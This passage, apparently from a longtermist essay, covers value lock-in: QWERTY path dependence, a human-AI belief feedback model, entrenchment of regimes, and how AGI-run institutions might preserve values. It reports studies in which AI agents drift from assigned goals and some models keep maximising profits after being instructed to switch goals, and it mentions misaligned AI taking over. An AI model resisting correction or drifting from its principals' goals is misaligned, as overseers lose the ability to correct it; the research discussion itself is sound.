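In the urn, a colour with twice as many balls is exactly twice as likely to be drawn. If it were more than twice as likely, one colour's share would eventually approach 100%, as in Arthur's market. If it were less than twice as likely, the shares would drift back to an even split whatever the early draws were. Two moral traditions could therefore keep their early shares of the population only if each gained followers almost exactly in proportion to its current share, and it is hard to see what would maintain that proportion for thousands of years.

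### Whether inferior options really get stuck

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard, though disputed, example of a bad option that won. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. They wrote in Reason (*Typing Errors*, 1996) that the Navy study measured its two groups of typists differently, in Dvorak's favour, and that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran it himself. Three ergonomic studies found Dvorak typists 2% to 6% faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY suited early typewriters,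 which jammed when neighbouring typebars rose in quick succession. Typing a book of 145,000 words would bring neighbouring bars together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

Laboratory results also conflict. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty trials, even when it had a large head start. But Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, found that this result disappears if people earn somewhat more when they fail to coordinate.

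QWERTY is at most an example of a slightly worse option lasting for more than a century. This is weak support for longtermist arguments about lock-in, which require lasting states that differ greatly in value. The worse an option is, the more people gain by switching away from it together, so small defects should generally last longer than large ones. Large defects can also last when the people who could change the arrangement benefit from it, which is more common in politics than in the choice of keyboard layouts.

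### Beliefs that people and AI models pass back and forth

Similar feedback may affect beliefs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose views then become training data for the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of chatbot use.

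In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate a fixed number. At each step, each of them takes a new, imperfect measurement. The people tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines their answers and announces the result. Each person then combines the announcement with their own measurements. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and people multiply the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value.

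The trouble comes from double counting. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. Each time confidence travels from the people to the AI and back, it comes out multiplied by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually correct everyone's beliefs. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady pace, so the earliest measurements dominate permanently. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of several settings. The group's belief approached the truth when the product was 0.9, and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

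With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, though they note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets larger. This matters because if the AI simply averages its users' confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. False beliefs then become fixed only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

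The theorem counts a belief as "false" if it does not converge exactly to the right number, so even very small errors qualify. With 100 people and equal values of λ₁ and λ₂ whose product is 1.1, the group's final error would typically be about a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement. If both sides trusted each other fully, it would be about a tenth. Errors that everyone shared would not average out. Overconfidence is the more serious failure, because the group would hardly respond if the true value later changed.

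Qiu and colleagues used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert. It was actually another copy of the same model, and it drew its opinions from the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In a debate about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion began near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds opinions were tightly clustered around 0.9. However, copies of one model may agree more readily than people do. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it did not test whether the group's beliefs could resist it.

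Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts in people's messages were spread across the tree. Their main measure used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

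They expected this diversity to fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements, although some other measures gave weaker results and one showed the opposite at one replacement. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure's result fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

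Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why diversity dropped. A new version may also handle some requests better or worse than the old one, which could change what people ask. And people who write about fewer subjects have not necessarily become harder to persuade. A better test would be to give people good contrary evidence and see whether heavy chatbot users respond to it less. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

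Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a related trap, in which relying on AI without checking its answers suits each individual but lowers shared standards. Hila treats such patterns as basins that people can leave when conditions change, since users who keep finding errors stop trusting the system. This account seems more realistic than the basic version of Qiu's model, in which people's trust stays the same however badly the AI performs.

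### Lock-in escape velocity

The processes described so far can make an outcome last without anyone intending it, but people in power often try to make outcomes last, and the power they already have helps them. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably keep control for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

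A group's control can grow in scope as well as duration. The group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws. MacAskill thinks even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

Lengthening the periods is not enough to make this work for ever. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be the chances that the leaders lose control in each successive stage, given that they have lasted until then. The chance that they never lose control is

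(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · (1 − f₃) · …

If no single stage is certain to end in failure, this product stays above zero only when the risks f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … have a finite sum. If every stage carries a 10% risk, the leaders have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages and no chance of getting through an endless series of them. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the risks add up to 20%, and the leaders have about an 81% chance of staying in power forever.

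An influence can matter enormously without lasting forever. If the stages start at ten years and double in length, 27 stages last more than a billion years in total. If the leaders face a constant 10% risk of losing their influence in each stage, they have about a 6% chance of lasting that long. But a constant risk per stage is a strict requirement, because the yearly risk has to keep falling as the stages get longer. The last stage is about 670 million years long, so a 10% risk over that stage means a yearly risk of roughly one in six billion.

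### Whether regimes have become safer with age

Past governments fell far short of this requirement. If they had faced a 10% risk in each doubling stage, nearly half would have lasted 1,270 years.

MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but they don't show that rulers become steadily more secure. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Yet parts of the same region later became strongholds of Protestantism, another rival to the Catholic Church. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, was executing Catholics. The Khmer Rouge seized power in Cambodia in 1975, were still purging their own ranks in 1978, and lost the capital to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979.

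Statistics showing that older regimes fall less often would not establish escape velocity either, because fragile regimes tend to fall first. Suppose half of all new regimes have a constant 10% chance of falling each year and the other half have a constant 1% chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5%. After fifty years nearly all the fragile regimes have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 1.1%. The average has fallen by four fifths, although no regime has become safer. Evidence of escape velocity would have to show that a particular regime became harder to remove because of how it had used its earlier power.

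MacAskill's argument depends mainly on whether new technology, such as AI-run institutions, removes dangers that brought down earlier rulers. His examples of purges support a different part of the argument, that people who gain the means to entrench themselves will often do so.

### From decades to permanence

An arrangement that has lasted fifty years is probably harder to change than most. But even a thousand-year record barely distinguishes one very low exit rate from another, and a fifty-year record is less informative still.

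It helps to know why something has lasted. Increasing returns protect an option against small changes in costs and tastes, but a major invention can let its rivals compete again. Petrol cars beat electric and steam cars in the early twentieth century, but better batteries brought electric cars back a hundred years later. Other arrangements may owe nothing to their early history. Galbraith and Kay point out that some things that look stuck are only slow to change, and would end up in the same place wherever they had started. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that people now apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which they can find increasing returns.

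A norm that is hard to change for a few decades can have permanent effects if people find a more durable way to preserve it in that time. A norm with a 1% chance of disappearing each year has a 74% chance of surviving the next thirty years. If people then build institutions that can preserve whatever values they hold, a norm that would otherwise have lasted about a century could last as long as those institutions do. MacAskill thinks this could happen to the values of the American founders. The US Constitution has helped liberal values survive in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States is the first to develop superintelligent AI and builds them into institutions that AI enforces.

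## How values and institutions could be preserved for millions of years

To keep its founders' values for millions of years, an AI-run institution would have to avoid everything that has ended or changed institutions in the past. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four such causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to remove all four.

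Removing only three of the four causes would not be enough. If each cause has its own yearly chance of ending a regime, the total chance of it ending in a given year is roughly the sum of the four. For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, that total has to stay below about 1 in 9.5 million.

### Why regimes have not lasted

Foreign armies are the most obvious cause of a society's institutions ending. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost stopped using guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm.

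New technology can change which values become common. Farming brought people together in larger groups, where hierarchies worked better, and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism spread.

Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought the threat of revolution forces even dictators to follow public opinion. *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2007) argues that he seriously overestimated this threat. If so, a dictator has more to fear from his own soldiers and officials than from the public, and loyal machines could replace those soldiers and officials.

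Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. In *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. A totalitarian regime therefore needs reliable successors. But future leaders who see how people live in freer countries may lose faith in the system, and a regime that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan regards it as the great political danger, alongside any technology that solves the succession problem. According to Econlib (2008), he put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

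### What abolishing ageing would change

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used historical data on political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they did not age. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said this would add only four years on average to a rule of about twelve. New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Their risk of losing power drops as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Few die of natural causes while in power, and most are removed by the people around them.

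Caplan is much more worried. He estimated an 80% chance that a Stalin who never aged would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after the real Stalin died. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year, or some 290 more years in power on average. Even on Caplan's estimate, a longer life alone would keep a ruler in power for centuries, not millions of years.

Sandberg's average could hide a few very long reigns. If one unageing dictator in fifty ruled for a thousand years, that reign would add about twenty years to the average. But all the rulers in the data aged, so their reigns provide little evidence about how common such cases would be.

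Regimes usually survive the death of a leader. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, 2016) covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. At that rate, a regime has about a 50% chance of surviving five such deaths. These figures are compatible with Caplan's account, because the Soviet and Chinese Communist Parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died but changed their policies. Statistics on how long regimes last can therefore overstate how long their values do.

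Abolishing ageing might even make coups more likely. *Alternation through Death* compares the Doges of Venice, who were elected for life at an average age of 68, with European kings, who came to the throne at an average age of 33. Venice had few coups or wars between leading families over several centuries, perhaps because rivals never had to wait long for a vacancy. If the ruler never died, rivals would have more reason to use force.

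### Storing values without loss

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin their argument with how values could be stored. Writing preserves a text but leaves later readers to decide how it applies. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of a new technology, because they recorded too little of what they believed. With AGI, an institution's founders could leave behind a mind that answers such questions. It might be a working computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. Its purpose could be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, protect a religion, or do whatever a particular group would have wanted.

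Computers make occasional errors, and error correction deals with them. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose that each copy of one bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, that copies fail independently, and that once a year a check resets every copy to the majority value. The chance that the majority is ever wrong is then:

| Copies | In one year | In a million years | In a billion years |
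|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% | 36% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.06% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of about 30, so lasting a thousand times longer takes only about four more copies.

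A mind contains far more than one bit, but real hardware is also far more reliable than this. Suppose an institution stores a petabyte (a million gigabytes) on memory where each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day, and repairs the copies daily. With three copies, about two million bits would be wrong after a billion years. With five, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 1 in 10,000.

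More efficient codes can make errors in a long message arbitrarily rare while adding only a modest amount of data. The simplest way to protect calculations from errors is to run every step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A calculation with w steps then takes a number of operations proportional to w · log(w), which is feasible even when w is very large.

This depends on regular repair and independent errors. Without repair, a copy with a 1% yearly error rate will more likely than not go wrong within 69 years, and extra copies don't help once most of them are wrong. They also don't help against an event that damages them all, such as a faulty update, just as extra planets don't protect humanity from a threat that reaches all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest spreading the copies around the Earth and eventually through space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe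 or deliberate action could destroy them all.

### Systems that carry out stored intentions

Rulers have always had to rely on people with wants of their own, such as survival and status. An institution with AGI could instead give all its essential work to machines. For this it would need to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution of this kind would face an easier version:

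- AI at about human level would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superhuman system.
- An institution that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to understand its own.
- The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. A group might prefer an AI that mostly shared its values to a long line of human successors who each changed them a little.

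A group gains the second advantage only after it has won power. While it is still competing, it can't rely on slow and expensive AI, so it may have to win with systems it understands poorly. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

AI systems that start out loyal could still change as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could regularly restore them to trusted earlier versions, ask several to judge important decisions separately, and have those that have seen little new material check the work of those that have seen more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal system. For a hard constitutional case, it could restart the original AI judge.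 MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that some of these methods would be seriously unethical to use on human minds, and perhaps on AI systems too. They discuss the methods partly because unscrupulous people might not care.

### Disasters, rebels and aliens

They next consider a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic power over the world. How a group might gain such power and what would happen if nobody did are separate questions.

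Natural disasters would pose little threat to the institution. Machines don't catch diseases, and asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, which an AI civilisation could survive on nuclear power or stored energy. If the institution instead faced the same natural risk as humanity, which Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

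Rebels would face an institution whose army and police never changed sides. In principle, it could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with perhaps the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Two more decades at those rates would cut the cost to between $1 and $2,400 a year, though current hardware is approaching physical limits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival military power, or escaping into space.

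Their main doubt concerns cyberattacks. If one power runs everything, all the copies might share the same flaw, in which case they would not fail independently. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical overall. A totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, which the article considers "a tall order".

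Aliens are the main exception to the argument, because they might be stronger than the institution when they first meet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a meeting is probably billions of years away, so it would not prevent stability for millions of years. The institution might also survive the meeting if occupied territory is easy to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut each small group of galaxies off from the rest, and an institution that controlled a whole group would never meet outsiders again.

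### How strong a claim this is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, and are less certain about goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show they have ruled out every source of drift.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, a society would need a yearly chance of leaving its stable state below about 1 in 9.5 trillion.

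These probabilities concern whether people could build such a society if enough of them wanted to, not whether anyone will. People might decide that stability would require giving up too much, fail to agree on what to preserve, or refuse to create anything they couldn't later change. Values might also settle down without any special effort, for instance if people stopped ageing and had no major technologies left to invent.

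### Long lives, designed successors and fixed beliefs

In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes further ways in which values could last, some of which don't require a single power to enforce them. One is that powerful people could stay alive. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Even if all of a dictator's associates were copies of him, this might not solve the problem that Sandberg identified, because human goals are partly selfish. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of one person could end up fighting each other. Each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge.

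Another way to preserve values is to design the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' goals. With enough biological knowledge, parents may be able to do the same for their children. A dictator who could create loyal citizens would not need to spy on them. Democracies could also lock in their values this way. If moral progress depends partly on young people growing up with different views from their parents, a society that designs its young may lose that source of progress.

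If designers model each generation on the previous one, they also copy its errors. Suppose each generation lasts 30 years and has a 99% chance of passing on a value. After 3,000 years, the chance that the value has survived unbroken is 37%. A society could keep these errors from building up by checking every generation against a stored original, but it would then depend on that original as heavily as an AI-run institution does.

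People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious believer might choose to become permanently certain, and social pressure could lead more moderate people to do something similar. Some of these changes would last because the person would not want to reverse them. For example, someone who wants to obey a particular teacher, and wants to keep that desire, has no reason to undo the change. This would matter most if the person held power for a very long time.

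The last mechanism is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented all major technologies. After that, no new invention could upset the existing order. MacAskill expects change to slow even earlier, as fewer discoveries remain, and thinks advanced AI would help leaders foresee problems and avoid mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a dominant institution could stay in power even before maturity, because it could adopt most new technologies itself and a powerless group would need an enormous advantage to overtake it.

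### Immortal things that still change

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality does not produce stable values. People change their values within a single lifetime. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, yet its behavior often changes, and it "consistently rots". Hanson also thinks there are good reasons to doubt that AGI will, as some people expect, keep its values in a separate part of its mind where learning could not affect them.

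Firms and nations are among his weaker examples, because they change partly through competition and through members leaving or dying, and a dominant institution run by AGI could avoid both. People who change their minds are better evidence, since the same person is there before and after. Software may be the most revealing example. An old program can stop working even though nobody has changed its code, because the computers and other programs around it have changed. An institution with perfectly preserved instructions would have the same problem in a changing world. It would have to either let the instructions become less useful or update them and risk changing their purpose.

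Hanson also argues that a very stable power would have to take over the world before it could impose its values everywhere, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that its rule could last forever, but not to the claim that its influence could last a billion years.

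### When learning changes a goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that perfect storage is not enough, because error correction protects data from damage but doesn't prevent changes that occur when an AI processes information correctly. Human values change because of hunger, age, social pressure, new facts and new arguments. AGI designers might be able to remove the first three causes. But every institution has to learn about the world to act in it, and if an AI's values are spread throughout its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them.

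Goals can also change when concepts do. A constitution written before digital minds existed might give every person one vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if digital people later count as persons, one vote per copy would give most of the power to whoever copied themselves fastest. If they don't count, millions of thinking beings might have no vote. Someone would have to decide what "person" means, and preserving the text perfectly would not settle that question.

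Restarting the original judge would help, but the judge would first have to learn what digital minds are. The verdict might then depend on who explained them and which arguments came first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their answers. If the copies disagree, or if a less informed copy strongly objects to a better-informed copy's conclusion, the institution would know that something may have gone wrong.

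The warning would sometimes be ambiguous. A judge who changes their mind after learning more may have drifted from the founders' values or come to understand them better. Which of these is right depends on whether the founders cared about the exact rule, the reasons behind it, or whatever they would have concluded after more thought.

Copies of one judge also share its weaknesses, so majority voting corrects errors in reasoning less well than errors in data. Five independent judges who each make a mistake in 1% of cases will reach a wrong majority verdict about once in 100,000 cases. But if a misleading argument fools every copy in one case in 1,000, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote. Judges with different designs would probably share fewer weaknesses, but it might be harder to give them all the same values.

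### How well current AI systems keep their goals

*Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, provides some early evidence about drift. The researchers gave AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the agents tended to drift further from their goals in long tasks that put them under pressure and required them to adapt. One apparent cause was that the agents became more likely to continue the patterns in a task's record as the record grew.

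*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the stock-trading test from that work with newer models. Each agent had to maximise a fund's profits while messages in the simulation urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from this goal, but the newer ones stayed almost perfectly on target. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test, where the agents had to switch goals partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Many of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had already bought.

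These results partly support the idea of restoring AI systems to a trusted state, since the newer models did well when they started without the older model's record. But an institution needs its records, and those records could pass one system's mistakes to the next. Systems that read the same misleading history may also make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would again fail to correct.

In another test, some models had the opposite problem. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the agent's main instruction from maximising profits to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept maximising profits. A system that keeps an old goal may look stable, but it will be hard to correct if the goal was a mistake. Menon and colleagues raise the same concern about drift-resistant agents in general.

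All the models in the 2026 study date from 2024 or 2025 and have more capable successors. The tests lasted only dozens of steps and did not track changes in the models themselves. They show that newer systems can be much steadier than older ones and that steadiness in one situation may not carry over to another, but they provide almost no evidence about a system that has to last a million years.

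### Stopping inquiry

If an institution cannot make its AI systems robust to new ideas, it could keep new ideas away from them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution facing a troubling dilemma might make a safe but second-best decision and then avoid the subject. In the extreme, it could end philosophy and halt technological progress. Even incoherent values might last indefinitely if nobody examined them.

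The possibility of blocking new ideas is a strong reply to the claim that drift is inevitable, but blocking them has serious drawbacks. Anyone trying to block only harmful ideas would have to understand them well enough to recognise them, and might be persuaded by them. A broad ban avoids that danger but also blocks useful ideas. It is also hard to stop philosophy without stopping technology, because new technologies raise philosophical questions, such as whether a digital mind can vote.

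A civilisation that stopped developing new technology too early would be stuck on Earth. Machines might outlast the planet's plants and animals, but the Sun will probably swallow Earth in seven or eight billion years. To last for trillions of years, an institution would have to develop space travel before halting technological progress, and would therefore have to keep its values intact during a long period of discovery.

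Stopping inquiry also affects which values could last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that careful reflection might lead every society to similar conclusions. If so, early choices would make a permanent difference only in societies that refused to reflect, and the most distinctive values to survive would be those their holders were least willing to question.

An institution could instead preserve a way of making decisions, such as democratic voting or open moral debate, and let the results change. MacAskill counts this as a form of lasting values, because values can include rules for their own revision. Nobody could predict what a society governed this way would believe after a million years, but its founders would still have shaped the far future if a different procedure would have led to a different outcome.

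## Many powers: lasting division, competition or agreement

An institution that dominates the world can preserve its values partly because no rival can interfere. If several powers survive, the values that last will depend on what the powers do to one another. They might be unable to take anything from each other, which would make the division between them permanent. They might keep competing until the values that spread best have displaced the rest. Or they might all arrive at similar values by reflection, in which case it would hardly matter how much each one controlled.

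### Why distant territory might be easy to hold

A country can lock in its own institutions without ruling the world. Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence points out that one country could use AGI to preserve its constitution. That constitution could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power.

Powers can keep their shares most easily under defence-dominance, when holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody found a better way to attack. At technological maturity, there would be no better way left to find, so defenders who had the advantage then would keep it.

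Space might favour defenders because everything in it is so far apart. Suppose a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, attacks an equally strong one in the Milky Way. It has three main options:

- **Beams.** A giant laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. It could destroy a planet, whose orbit is predictable. It would miss a habitat that had changed course at random at any time in the past five million years.
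- **Projectiles.** A guided projectile can home in on a moving target but travels slower than light. At 90% of light speed, the defender could see the launch about 280,000 years before impact, and would only have to nudge the projectile off course.
- **Invasion.** Invaders have to slow down when they arrive, which makes them conspicuous, and then build up an industry in a galaxy whose owner already has one.

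Slowing down also takes a great deal of fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of 13.6 tonnes, nearly half a million times the mass of its payload, to bring 30 grams to a stop from 80% of light speed. The first settlers of an empty galaxy can manage this, because 30 grams of self-copying machinery may be all they need. An invader has to deliver a payload large enough to defeat a civilisation, or a tiny one that must grow while the defenders attack it.

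For reasons like these, the podcaster Robert Wiblin argued in June 2026 that known physics strongly favours defenders in wars between galaxies, and that mature civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first.

The argument is weaker over shorter distances. Between stars four light-years apart, an attacker's information is eight years out of date instead of five million. Near Earth, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, manoeuvring and tracking now favour attackers, although the US Space Force could offset this by concentrating on defensive technology and tactics. Goodman's claim is compatible with Wiblin's, since satellites follow predictable orbits close to their enemies. But it suggests that any stable division of the galaxies would follow a period when attackers had the advantage, during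 which one power might win everything.

Some dangers would also get past any local defence. Jordan Stone lists galaxy-scale risks and notes that nearly all of them either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. It would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, defending one's own galaxy would give no protection, and everyone would need some say over what everyone else did.

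### What it costs to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know whether a civilisation could settle the whole reachable universe. They start with the power supply, a swarm of solar collectors built around the Sun with material from the planet Mercury. Machines begin with one square kilometre of panels and use the energy from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. They calculate that, on their assumptions, this process would use up Mercury in 31 years.

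Fixed launchers, such as very long electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, so that the probes carry fuel only for braking. In the fusion version, each probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of light speed. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at that speed, and each gets two probes in case one hits a speck of dust. The total energy of motion is 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the swarm captures a third as useful power, and the launchers waste half of that. The time needed is therefore

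1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds

or six hours of the swarm's output. Probes that brake with antimatter could fly at 99% of light speed and reach over four billion galaxies, for less energy.

These figures depend heavily on the 30-gram payload, which nobody knows how to build. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is a long time politically but very short compared with the journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg present the scheme as allowed by known physics, not as an engineering plan.

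If these estimates are even roughly right, many groups could gather enough energy to take part. A group with 1% of the swarm's power could collect enough for the entire six-hour launch in 25 days, and one with 0.01% could do it in under seven years. Energy would then do little to limit who took a share of the universe, and access to the swarm and the launchers would matter much more.

### How the first owners could become the last

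If owners can defend their star systems, the first allocation could last as long as civilisation does. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill considers several ways to allocate them. Under "finders keepers", most of the resources go to whoever is most powerful when settlement begins. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. A principled procedure might avoid both problems, but if people chose the wrong principle, its results would last just as long. Owners could later trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

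Finders keepers may reward an early start less than it seems. Over intergalactic distances, a slightly faster probe can overtake one that left much earlier. A probe sent to Andromeda at 80.1% of light speed would arrive before one sent at 80%, even if it left 3,900 years later. A lead of a few decades is therefore worth little unless the leader already has the fastest probes that physics allows, or uses the lead to stop others from launching.

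The second possibility is already an open question near Earth. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how they might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it.

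Even without an attack, a lead might grow until it was decisive. *How to Make the Future Better* notes that the solar system contains vast unclaimed resources, including about a billion times as much solar energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that took most of them could outgrow all the others. A rush for space would then end with a single dominant institution, so there might not be several owners for defence-dominance between galaxies to protect.

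People who want a different allocation may have to agree on one early. According to an 80,000 Hours interview, all humans still live on or just above one planet, but their descendants will eventually be too scattered to coordinate. The first ships to leave would therefore have to carry any rule meant to bind all their descendants.

### Treaties that their own armies would enforce

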